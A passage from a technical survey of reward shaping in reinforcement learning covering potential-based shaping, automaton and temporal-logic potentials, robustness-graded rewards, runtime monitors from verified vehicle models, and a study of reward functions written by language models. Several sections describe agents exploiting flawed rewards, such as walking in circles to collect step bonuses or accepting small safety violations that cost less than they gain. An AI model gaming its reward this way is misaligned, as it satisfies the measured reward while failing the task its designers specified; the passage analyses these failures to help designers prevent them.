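The idea behind the converse is that if two runs from the same state collect different shaping totals, shaping can reverse the agent's choice between them in some process. Suppose the totals are 0.3 and 0.1, and the original reward favours the second run by 0.1. Shaping favours the first run by 0.2, so the agent now prefers the first. To rule this out in every process, all runs from a state s must collect the same total, which we call −Φ(s). This total is the shaping term for the first step plus γ times the total from the next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the formula above.

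In a particular process, terms that do not come from a potential may also preserve the optimal policies. In the two-route example, taking 0.1 off the first step of the long route leaves the short route optimal, although no potential that is zero at the end states produces that term. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But a designer who does not know the transition probabilities, like the one in the impossibility theorem, can rely only on potentials, apart from trivial changes such as doubling every reward.

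### Shaping as a first guess at the values

The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows exactly how shaping affects learning for one common family of algorithms.

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After a step with reward r, it moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards r plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping from Φ. The other receives no shaping but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). On the same step, the shaped learner's error is

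r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, ·) − Q₀(s, a),

and the unshaped learner's error is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s).

These are equal, so both tables change by the same amount, and by induction they always differ by Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the two learners behave identically if they choose actions only by comparing estimates within a state, as most methods do.

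For an agent that stores its values in a table, a potential acts as an initial estimate of those values, which experience then corrects. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. With that potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward. For a grid in which each move earns a reward of −1 and goes the intended way about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the optimal value of each state as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

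Poor initial estimates can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if the estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, that time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries something else whenever a result falls short of its estimate.

The equivalence holds for tabular learning, but neural networks can behave differently. Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025 in which adding a constant to the potential improved deep reinforcement learning, although in theory the constant only shifts every return equally.

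### A faster way to the wrong route

Because potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, it can neither break nor create agreement between a reward function and a specification. In the two-route example, any potential Φ that is zero at the target and the pit gives the short route a value of 0.9 − Φ(start) and the long route a value of 0.729 − Φ(start). The short route still leads by 0.171, as it did without shaping.

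Suppose the designer tries to draw the agent into the corridor by giving its first state a potential of 5 and every other state 0. Entering the corridor now earns a shaping bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The next step brings a penalty of 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the two cancel. Early in training the agent may well prefer the corridor, because it learns about the bonus before the penalty. A designer who stopped training at that point might believe that the shaping had fixed the reward, but with more training the agent would go back to the short route.

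A perfect potential, equal to the optimal values, makes matters even worse. These values are 0.9 at the start and 0.81, 0.9 and 1 along the corridor, so the first step into the corridor gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and every later step on the long route gives 0. The agent can learn in a single step that the long route is worse by 0.171. Without shaping, an ordinary Q-learner needs four trips to pass the target reward back through the corridor, one state at a time.

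The designer therefore has to fix the reward first, for example with a higher discount factor or a large enough penalty. Shaping then helps the agent find the right route faster.

### End states and the discount

The cancellation leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes only if the episode never ends. If the episode ends at step T, the agent's return includes this discounted potential of the final state.

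If the pit has a potential of −1.9 and the other states have a potential of 0, entering the pit adds 0.9 × (−1.9) = −1.71 to the reward, which is exactly the threshold penalty found earlier. The two routes then tie. At any lower potential the long route is better, so the shaping term changes the optimal policy even though it has the potential-based form. If the episode did not end and the agent had to stay in the pit, each further step would add (0.9 − 1) × (−1.9) = 0.19. After discounting, these additions would cancel the 1.71 penalty in full, and the short route would be best again. The same formula therefore acts as a penalty if the program ends the episode at the pit, but can guide learning without changing the optimal policy if the episode continues.

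The step costs in the previous section follow the same pattern. Subtracting 1 from the reward at each step is the same as multiplying the target reward by nine and adding shaping from a potential of 10 everywhere except the target. If the agent has to stay in the pit, the shaping cancels out. If the pit ends the episode, its potential of 10 is never subtracted, which leaves a bonus of 9 for falling in. This is why the agent preferred to jump.

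The standard safeguard is to set Φ to zero at every end state. Bahrpeyma stresses that a learned potential will not satisfy this condition by itself, so the designer has to impose it. When a time limit ends the episode, the potential must also be zero once time runs out, so it must depend on the time remaining. Otherwise the agent can gain by being in a high-potential state at that point.

Leaving out the factor γ is another easy mistake. Suppose γ is 0.99, the state beside the target has a potential of 10, and the target has a potential of 0 and a reward of 1. Entering the target gives a shaping reward of −10. Under the correct formula, waiting beside it gives −0.1 per step, which also adds up to −10 when discounted over an unending run, so entering is better by the reward of 1. If the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, waiting gives 0 and entering gives a total of −9, so the agent never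 enters.

### Potentials from a task automaton

Distance to the target doesn't help when the task has several stages. Ng and colleagues used another grid in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. They recorded the collected flags in the state and made the potential rise with each one. A specification's automaton already keeps this kind of record, so a designer can derive the potential from the formula.

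Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, give the example of a robot that must see that its patient takes medication, but not before lunch. If we ignore the case where both happen in the same step, the automaton has four states. It starts in "nothing yet", moves to "lunch eaten" after lunch, and then to "done" when the patient takes the medication. If the patient takes the medication before lunch, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there. Camacho and colleagues shaped rewards over such automata for standard planning programs. They reported that this greatly improved performance on modified problems from a planning competition and preserved the optimal policies.

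Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a potential by the smallest number of automaton transitions to acceptance. They treat states that cannot reach acceptance as one transition further away than the furthest state that can. A constant κ sets the scale. For the medication task, the potentials are:

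| Automaton state | Distance to acceptance | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 0 |
| Lunch eaten | 1 | κ/2 |
| Done | 0 | 1 |
| Failed | 3 | −κ/2 |

The reward for each step is the new potential minus the old one, without discounting, and it replaces the original reward of 1 for completing the task. The intermediate potentials cancel, so a run's total reward is the potential of the automaton state in which it ends. The robot gets κ/2 as soon as the patient has had lunch, instead of earning nothing until it completes the whole task by chance.

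Unlike the potential used by Ng and colleagues, this one is not zero where runs end, so the choice of κ matters. Suppose one policy completes the task with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives the medication too early, while another completes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs out of time after lunch. Their values are 0.6 − 0.2κ and 0.5 + 0.25κ, so the worse policy has the higher value once κ exceeds about 0.22. Lavaei and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if κ is smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best, which the designer usually doesn't know. The gap is 0.1 here if these are the only two policies.

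According to their theorem, the shaped and original rewards then have the same optimal policies, but the proof establishes only one direction. Any policy that is optimal for the shaped reward also maximises the satisfaction probability, so the reward is consistent. But if two policies both succeed with probability 0.6, the shaped reward is higher for the one that makes more progress in its failed runs. Most designers would welcome that. A designer who wants to keep exactly the same optimal policies can leave the original reward in place, add the differences in potential, and set the potential to zero at success, at failure and when time runs out. Any scale then preserves the optimal policies, but a robot that runs out of time after lunch loses the κ/2 it had gained.

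In 2020 Lavaei and colleagues tried shaping on a seven-dimensional model of a car that had to get past an obstacle on a two-lane highway. Without shaping, the agent had no success in 10,000 episodes. With shaping, it learned the task in fewer than 5,000. This was a single task, and the paper does not describe the potential in detail. A plain reach-avoid automaton would offer little guidance there, because it has only one transition between the start and acceptance. In the two-route example, such an automaton stays in the same state along the whole corridor. Its potential gives the agent no guidance until the end, because distance in the automaton counts stages of the task rather than steps in the world. Potentials built from ranked requirements, which the next section covers with graded rewards, can guide the agent within a stage.

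### Average reward and ω-regular specifications

For average reward, the shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over T steps these terms add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded, as it always is in a finite process, their average goes to zero as T grows, so shaping leaves the average reward of every policy unchanged. The earlier reward of 1 per step once the agent has reached the target therefore remains consistent under any such shaping.

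Bonuses that are not potential-based can still do harm. Suppose an agent can earn 0.1 on every other step by pacing back and forth, for an average of 0.05 per step. If its only chance of reaching the target is a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.04 and otherwise leaves it stuck, the gamble averages 0.04, so the agent paces even though the specification calls for the gamble.

For ω-regular specifications such as "visit b again and again", one existing translation uses a lottery much like that of Zeitler and colleagues. Each accepting transition of the automaton (here, each visit to b) earns a reward with a small probability 1 − ζ, and nothing else is rewarded. With ζ at 0.99, a successful agent needs 100 visits on average to receive its first reward.

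In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) keep the lottery, in which each accepting transition leads to the success state with probability 1 − ζ, but they give a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it ends the run. The expected number of accepting transitions is then the probability of reaching the success state divided by 1 − ζ. The new reward multiplies every policy's value by the same factor, so it ranks policies as the old one did, but the agent receives reward much earlier. A designer can also drop the lottery and give a reward of ζⁱ for an accepting transition that follows i others, so that discounting occurs only when the agent earns a reward.

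This method shapes the reward without a potential. It is safe because the new reward is exactly linked to the old one, and like the old one it requires ζ to be close enough to 1 for the process at hand. Suppose one policy has an even chance of visiting b forever and otherwise never visits it, while another always makes 80 visits and then stops. At ζ = 0.99 their values are 50 and about 55, so the agent prefers the second policy, which never satisfies the specification. At ζ = 0.999 the values are 500 and about 77, so it prefers the first. Hahn and colleagues prove that a sufficient ζ always exists, but they give no formula for it and report no experiments.

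### Potentials that change during training

The theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes a fixed potential. In practice, the best available guess at the potential often improves as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey examines which guarantees still hold when the shaping rule changes as well.

An automaton potential does not count as changing in this sense. Its value moves during a run because the automaton moves, but the rule that assigns the values stays fixed, so the original theorem covers it in the enlarged process. A rule that really changes needs a result from 2012 by Devlin and Kudenko. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, the shaping term must be

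γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

with the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. The next step then subtracts exactly what this one added, and the sum again reduces to −Φ₀(s₀), given bounded potentials and zero at end states.

Many deep-learning methods store past steps and train on them repeatedly, which makes it easy to break this pairing. Suppose the potential of every state has risen by 0.1 since the agent stored a step, and the program recomputes the potential of the state entered but keeps the old value for the state left. With γ at 0.99, the step's reward is then too high by 0.099. If this happens at every step, the agent gets a bonus worth 9.9 over an unending run, enough to keep it away from a target worth 1. Recomputing both potentials with the current rule avoids this. The agent then faces a series of ordinary shaping problems. Bahrpeyma notes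 that each has the same optimal policies as the original task, but that no theorem establishes how well a neural network will learn as the rewards change.

The survey also covers shaping terms that leave the optimal policy unchanged but are not differences of a potential over states. One family lets the designer add any bonus, such as one for visiting unfamiliar states, as long as the reward function subtracts it in full before the episode ends. The amount subtracted grows with the delay to offset the discount. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 requires a subtraction of 0.27 if it comes 100 steps later. A method from 2025 instead uses the agent's value estimates to adjust each bonus, so that an action worse for the task never looks better overall. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with rare rewards, this method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses where earlier corrections had lost it.

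Bahrpeyma finds much less theory on whether shaping helps. The existing results cover particular constructions, such as one that combines shaping with novelty bonuses and provably needs fewer samples.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly ask a language model to write the shaping terms. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how this goes wrong. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, a description of each task and asked it for a reward function in Python, then trained an agent on that function, usually for 3,000 episodes. In another condition, the language model could revise its function up to three times after short trial runs, using the results and automatic warnings about likely faults. The functions did not have to be potential-based, so they were not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

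The table gives average success rates, in percent, over the last 100 episodes for four of the nine grid tasks, with ten training runs per condition.

| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Find a way through a locked corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Reach a goal past lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
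| Reach a goal through four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Shaping helped most where the task had clear stages and the agent rarely succeeded without it. In the lava task, a reach-avoid problem, every kind of shaping gave a lower average than no shaping, although results varied widely between runs.

One of the most damaging faults was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. In the key-and-door task, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, as the bicycle agent had 28 years earlier, and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 on every step of a long run adds up to at most 2 after discounting, twice a target reward of 1. Their automatic check flags functions that give the agent a lot of reward even though it rarely completes the task.

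Other functions contained errors about the environment, such as using one action's number for another. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely. Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

The automatic warnings contribute less to the gains from revision than they appear to in the table. When Wang and colleagues gave the language model only the numerical results and asked it to try again, success fell to 68.6% in the key-and-door task and 11.5% in the corridor. When they added a fixed list of common faults, without saying which one had occurred, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap to the full method was within the noise.

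They then gave both conditions the list and the full interface description, and repeated the comparison on these two tasks with three language models: Haiku 4.5, the larger Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. After correction for multiple comparisons, revision made no significant difference in any of the six cases. The warnings can also mislead. In a small test with three runs per condition, turning off the check for reward flooding raised success in the corridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because the check had been prompting changes to functions that already worked.

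A language model can write a potential instead of a reward. Fixed code would then compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and set Φ to zero at the end states. Whatever mistakes the language model made, the potential could not give an agent more reward for walking in circles than for reaching the goal. Bahrpeyma lists a similar method from 2026, in which a model that handles both images and text updates the potential from comparisons between runs. A poor potential could still slow learning so much that the agent failed to find the goal in 3,000 episodes.

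## Graded rewards computed from the specification

A formula gives only a verdict on a whole run. A car that exceeds the limit by 1 km/h and a car that exceeds it by 50 both violate "always within the speed limit", so the verdict gives the learner no hint that the first car is closer to complying. Many designers therefore compute a number from the formula, called the robustness value. Its sign tells whether the run satisfies the formula, and its size tells by what margin. (The robust translations of Alur and colleagues are a different idea.)

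### From a verdict to a margin

Robustness values usually accompany signal temporal logic, whose formulas compare measured quantities with thresholds and can include time limits such as "within 60 seconds". Every basic comparison has a margin. For "speed at most 15 m/s", the margin is 15 minus the speed. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, give the standard rules for combining margins:

| Formula | Value |
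|---|---|
| not φ | minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the lowest value of φ over time |
| eventually φ | the highest value of φ over time |

Suppose a car must always drive at 15 m/s or less and stay at least 20 metres behind the car in front.

| Step | Speed | Gap | Speed margin | Gap margin | Smaller margin |
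|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 26 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The lowest entry in the last column is 1, so the run has a robustness value of 1. According to *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a positive value implies that the run satisfies the formula, and the magnitude reflects how strongly. Here, the run would still satisfy the formula if every margin had a measurement error smaller than 1.

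### What the minimum hides

Now suppose the car is travelling at 18 m/s with a gap of 12 metres. The margins are −3 and −8, so the value is −8. If the car slows to 15 m/s while the gap stays at 12 metres, it is no longer speeding. The value is still −8, though, so the agent gets no credit for fixing one of its two faults.

The choice of units determines which violation sets the reward. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin is −10.8 instead of −3, so speed now sets the reward and widening the gap doesn't increase it. The verdict is the same in both units, but the learner receives different guidance. Dividing each margin by a typical range removes the units, but the designer has to choose the ranges, and that choice determines how many metres of gap count as much as one metre per second of speed.

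The minimum over time causes a similar problem. Once the gap has dropped to 12 metres, nothing the car does later can raise the value of the "always" formula above −8.

The value of a whole run is also known only at the end. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) gives each unfinished run an interval that must contain its final value. After the three steps in the table, the final value can be at most 1 but may be much lower. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards each change in the robustness of the run so far. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final value minus the initial one, as differences in potential do. This reward is zero once the value can no longer change, so the method adds other terms, including one that keeps giving feedback after a safety violation.

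### When a higher average margin means more failures

In a deterministic system, a designer can reward the agent once, at the end of the run, with the run's robustness value. If any run has a positive value, the run with the highest value satisfies the formula, so this reward is consistent.

In a random system, the policy with the highest expected robustness may not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. Suppose one driving policy always achieves a robustness of 1, while another achieves 6 in half of its runs and −3 in the rest. The second policy averages 1.5, so the agent prefers it, although it breaks the rules in half of its runs. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) therefore do not maximise expected robustness in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, and use it only as an additional measure of the finished policy.

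Capping the value at 1 and −1 would fix this example, because the policies would then average 1 and 0. But lowering the cap makes the reward more like a pass/fail verdict, which gives the learner little guidance.

### A reward from a verified vehicle model

In 2023, Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, derived their formula from a verified model of a vehicle. The model is a hybrid system, which means that a controller acts at separate moments while the vehicle moves continuously. They adapted it from a model of a train protection system. It repeats three steps:

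1. The controller chooses an acceleration. At or below the speed limit, it may choose anything from full braking, −B, to full acceleration, A. At or above the limit, it may not choose a positive acceleration.
2. The protection system measures the distance to the point where the next speed limit begins. If this distance is S or less, it overrides the controller and brakes fully.
3. The vehicle moves for at most ε seconds before the controller acts again.

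For a vehicle at speed v and an upcoming limit d, the critical distance is

S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε).

The first term is the distance needed to brake from v to d. The second is the extra distance needed if the vehicle accelerates fully for ε seconds before braking. With A and B at 3 m/s² and ε at 0.1 seconds, a car doing 80 km/h must start braking about 66 metres before a 40 km/h zone.

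A proof establishes that every run of the model is safe. A method called ModelPlex then uses a theorem prover to turn the model into a runtime monitor, a formula simple enough to evaluate at every step. The monitor compares the state before and after the agent chooses an acceleration. If the formula holds, the model allows that choice, so the safety proof covers it. The monitor accepts a choice in three cases:

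- The speed is at or below the limit, the acceleration is between −B and A, and the distance is greater than S.
- The speed is at or above the limit, the acceleration is between −B and 0, and the distance is greater than S.
- The distance is S or less, and the acceleration is exactly −B.

This monitor rejects a driver who accelerates just before a slower zone, even though the car has not yet broken any limit. A penalty based on the monitor therefore comes early, as Massiani and colleagues recommend.

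#### Grading the monitor

Qian and Mitsch grade the monitor with the usual minimum for "and" and maximum for "or". Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s in an 80 km/h zone, 100 metres before the 40 km/h zone, and the agent chooses an acceleration of 1 m/s². The first case holds, and its smallest margin is 2, the difference between the chosen acceleration and the maximum, A. The minimum compares metres, metres per second and metres per second squared as if they were the same unit, so the value here reflects the strength of the engine rather than either speed limit.

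Equalities need special treatment. "Acceleration equals −B" is usually read as "at least −B and at most −B", which has a value of 0 when it holds and a negative value otherwise. Including it in an "and" would keep the minimum at 0 or less, whatever the other margins were. Qian and Mitsch therefore leave out an equality that holds and grade the rest of the "and". If the equality fails, the value is minus the size of the error.

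When the same car is 40 metres before the slower zone, S is about 50 metres. If the agent brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 3, the value is −1. If it brakes at exactly 3, the value jumps to about 10, because the car is about 10 metres past the point where braking must begin. A larger positive value here means that the car is further past that point, which does not indicate greater safety.

A lemma shows that the monitor's formula holds if the graded value is positive and fails if it is negative. A value of 0 is inconclusive because "less than the limit" and "at most the limit" both have a margin of 0 at the limit, where only the second is true. A formula that uses only comparisons allowing equality holds exactly when the value is 0 or more, and one that uses only strict comparisons holds exactly when the value is positive.

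#### Adding the value to the reward

The agent receives its ordinary reward for making progress whenever the monitor accepts its choice. When the monitor rejects the choice, the reward function adds the monitor's negative value. Qian and Mitsch ignore positive values because rewarding a wide margin might make the agent drive too cautiously. Ignoring them also avoids rewarding the car for being deep in the braking zone.

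The result is a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, so a small violation may cost less than it gains. Qian and Mitsch note that the relative size of the two rewards decides which one takes priority. They propose several scaling functions, all of which keep the sign of the value:

- *Strong penalty* cubes negative values. A violation of 2 then costs 8, but a violation of 0.5 costs only 0.125, so this function makes small violations cheaper.
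- *Boundary preference* replaces a positive value r with 1/r, to encourage driving close to the limit. A margin of 0.01 earns 100, while an overshoot of 0.01 costs 0.01, so an agent with imperfect control would have reason to accept frequent small violations.
- *Distance preference* gives the most reward at a chosen margin, such as 10 km/h below the limit.

The designer can also scale only the parts of the monitor that involve certain variables. For example, a car with better brakes than the model assumes may violate the monitor harmlessly by braking hard, so speeding should be penalized more than hard braking. One scaling function takes the cube root of speed violations smaller than 1 and the cube of larger ones, so an excess of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.79 and an excess of 2 gives a penalty of 8.

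When the goal rewards are never positive, Qian and Mitsch also recommend subtracting a fixed amount for each violation, equal to the absolute value of the lowest goal reward, so that even small violations get a large penalty.

But the lemma applies only to the check on a single choice and does not show that the policy with the highest total reward is safe. Suppose the worst goal reward is −1, each slow step reduces the total reward by 0.2, and a violation of 0.1 lets the car avoid ten slow steps. The violation reduces the total by 1.1, while the ten slow steps would reduce it by 2, so the best policy commits the violation. The safety proof would apply to a policy that passed every check, provided that the real vehicle behaved like the model.

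#### The experiment

Qian and Mitsch tested their rewards in a driving simulator with successive speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h, where each of the first three zones was 250 metres long. The baseline agent had a hand-written reward that penalised slow driving, energy use, jerky movement and speeding. For the other agents, a term from the monitor replaced the speeding penalty. In one configuration, the car had to meet each new limit before its zone began. The other configuration was deliberately unusual and favoured meeting a limit by the end of its zone, to show that the monitor could influence behaviour.

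| Reward | When to meet the limit | Epochs to converge | Reward at convergence | Violations of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written baseline | n/a | 3,000 | −200 | n/a |
| Monitor value on violation | Before the zone | 1,250 | −300 | Some agents, when the next limit was lower |
| Monitor value on violation | By the end of the zone | 1,750 | −325 | None |
| Same, with speed scaling | By the end of the zone | 3,000 | −310 | On entering the 40 km/h zone |
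| Potential based on the monitor | By the end of the zone | 2,250 | −300 | None |

The rewards at convergence are not comparable because each agent had its own reward function. When Qian and Mitsch scored all the agents by the baseline reward, the baseline agent did best. The others stayed further below the speed limit.

Three of the four new rewards converged in fewer epochs than the baseline, but the baseline agent had a learning rate ten times higher, so the rewards may not explain the difference. A sign-preserving function can still lead to unsafe behaviour, most clearly in the agent with speed scaling, which learned to reach 80 km/h at the end of the 80 km/h zone and then entered the next zone too fast. Qian and Mitsch suggest stronger scaling for some of the remaining violations, or a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

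The potential-based agent's success is harder to interpret. The description of the experiment suggests that the potential replaced the speeding penalty. If so, the policy-invariance theorem implies that the potential could not enforce a speed limit by itself. The shaping term also used a γ of 1, which preserves the optimal policy only if the learner does not discount rewards either.

### Partial credit for subtasks

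A single robustness value gives little guidance on a task with several stages. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) introduced SPECTRL, a language and tool for such tasks. A designer combines four constructs: "achieve b", "φ ensuring b", "φ₁; φ₂" (φ₁, then φ₂) and "φ₁ or φ₂". For example, a drone might have to reach q and then p while avoiding a building and keeping some fuel.

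SPECTRL grades "reach x" as 1 minus the distance to x, and "avoid O" as the distance to O. It combines these grades with the usual minimum and maximum. Grading a sequence this way would require looking back over the whole run to find the best moment to count the first subtask as complete. The agent has to act before the run is over, so SPECTRL builds a task monitor, an automaton that tracks the current stage, and lets the policy choose when to move to the next one. The monitor also stores numbers in registers, which in the drone example hold how closely the drone reached q and p, its smallest distance from the building, and its lowest fuel level. A finished run earns the minimum of these four values.

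An unfinished run would earn minus infinity, so SPECTRL replaces that with partial credit:

(closest approach to the next stage) + 2C(d − D) + L.

Here d is the number of stages completed, D is the total number, C is an upper bound on the size of the first term, and L is a lower bound on the reward of any finished run. With two stages, C = 10 and L = −10, a run that completes no stage earns between −60 and −40. A run that completes one stage earns between −40 and −20, and a finished run earns more than −10. A run always earns more by getting closer to the next stage, but never more than it would by completing that stage.

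The shaped reward therefore keeps the order of individual runs, which is enough to preserve the optimal policy in a deterministic system. In a random system, the agent compares policies by their average reward, and that order can change. Suppose one policy finishes half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise earns −50 in the first stage. Another finishes 40% of the time, for the same reward, and otherwise earns −30 in the second stage. Their averages are −24.5 and −17.6, so the agent prefers the second policy even though it succeeds less often.

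Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on seven navigation tasks with slightly random motion, the longest with five targets in sequence, and it reached a success rate of at least 97% on each. A method that used the robustness value directly as the reward performed comparably on some of the simpler tasks but did poorly on sequences of three or more targets, as did a method with explicit constraints. Neither method tracked which targets had been visited, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. A version of SPECTRL with the monitor but no partial credit does isolate it, and that version also had trouble, especially on long sequences. The direct robustness reward worked on a task that required moving a cart right and then back left without dropping a pole, but learning took longer than with SPECTRL.

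### Ranking safety above target above comfort

The minimum treats all requirements alike, but avoiding a crash matters more than a comfortable ride. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) sorts requirements into three ranks, with safety first, then the target, then comfort.

Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The others score 1 if they hold and lose points in proportion to the violation, down to 0 for the worst possible one. The potential of a state is

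Ψ(s) = Σ (own score) × (product of the scores of all higher-ranked requirements),

where the sum runs over all requirements. Suppose a car has not crashed, has completed 60% of its lap, and has comfort scores of 1 and 0.5. Its potential is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.5. If it crashes, its potential is 0, however comfortable the ride. While the car is safe, an improvement in any score raises the potential, so no requirement hides the others as it would under a minimum.

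The agent receives a base reward of 1 for meeting the target, plus Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) on every step. Berducci and colleagues state that this preserves the optimal policy when there is no discounting. But the potential is not zero at every end state, so, like the potential of Lavaei and colleagues, it can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy completes the lap with probability 0.6 and otherwise crashes, while another completes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs out of time in the state just described. A completed lap with perfect comfort scores earns 1 plus a final potential of 4. If every completed lap has perfect comfort scores, the policies' expected returns are 3 and 3.75, leaving out the initial potential, which is the same for both. The second policy has the higher shaped return, although the first has the higher base reward. Many designers would also choose the second policy,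 since it never crashes, but the shaping term has changed the task.

The 2021 experiments also trained with a discount factor of 0.99, but the shaping term did not include it. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* later added the discount factor to the shaping term.

Berducci and colleagues compared their reward with four other kinds. The first was a reward that experts wrote by hand for each environment. The second was the robustness value of the whole episode, and the third was robustness over a sliding window of recent states. The fourth was a weighted sum of the requirements, with weights that were either equal or decreased by rank. The table gives the percentage of 50 test episodes that were safe and reached the target.

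| Task | Hand-written | Whole-run robustness | Windowed robustness | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a lap | 74 | 32 | 0 | 69 | 75 | 73 |
| Follow a car | 97 | 12 | 0 | 73 | 81 | 99 |
| Land a spacecraft | 72 | 0 | 49 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Walk on flat ground | 99 | 45 | 0 | 40 | 43 | 96 |
| Walk over obstacles | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 85 |

The hierarchical reward was the best or within three points of the best on every task. With whole-run robustness as the reward, the spacecraft was safe in 92% of episodes and the walker on difficult ground in 98%, but neither ever reached its target. Berducci and colleagues attribute this to taking the minimum over the requirements, which can let the dominant one mask the others even after normalisation. The weighted sums did well at landing the spacecraft but poorly at walking, so weights that suit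 one task may not suit another.

Comfort requirements can also conflict with one another. When Berducci and colleagues added them to the lap task, the car stayed below the maximum speed on 99% of steps, up from 36%, and drove smoothly on 70%, up from 32%. But it stayed above the minimum speed on only 48% of steps, down from 89%.

In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to eight simulated tasks, including walking with two-legged and four-legged robots. They again report faster learning and better results than the alternatives, and the driving policies also worked on small real race cars.

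### Reward monitors that pay at every step

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, object that SPECTRL still gives its reward only at the end of a run. Their monitors reward the agent at every step with the formula's current value, which lies between 0 and 1. Registers hold the running minimum for "always" and the running maximum for "eventually". The monitor's size grows linearly with the length of the formula. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all other rewards with a fixed value, zero or negative, for the rest of the run.

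They compared these graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors and with each environment's original reward. They measured the average degree of task completion over all of training, which favours rewards that lead to fast learning. The table shows the results, in percent, for five of the twelve environments.

| Environment | Original reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a two-link arm | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
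| Swing up a pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Drive a car up a hill | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Cross a frozen lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Conveyor belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |

The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in eleven of the twelve environments, all except the frozen lake, though often by only a point or two. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in small grids, measures of distance to the goal don't account for obstacles and can lead the agent to the wrong area. The completion measure is also graded, which probably helps the graded monitor.

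Rewarding partial satisfaction can also make the reward inconsistent with the specification. Suppose one policy always gets 90% of the way to a target and stays there, while another reaches the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes no progress. If the first policy reaches its stopping point as quickly as the second reaches the target, the monitor gives the first more reward, even though the first never satisfies the specification.

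### Reward machines with clocks

Bozkurt and colleagues reward the agent for satisfying a formula in signal temporal logic, rather than for the margin by which it does so. They translate the formula into an automaton with a clock. If the formula says that the agent must return to base within 30 steps of each visit to a target, every visit starts a new timer, and the automaton keeps a list of the running timers. The agent sees this list as part of the state.

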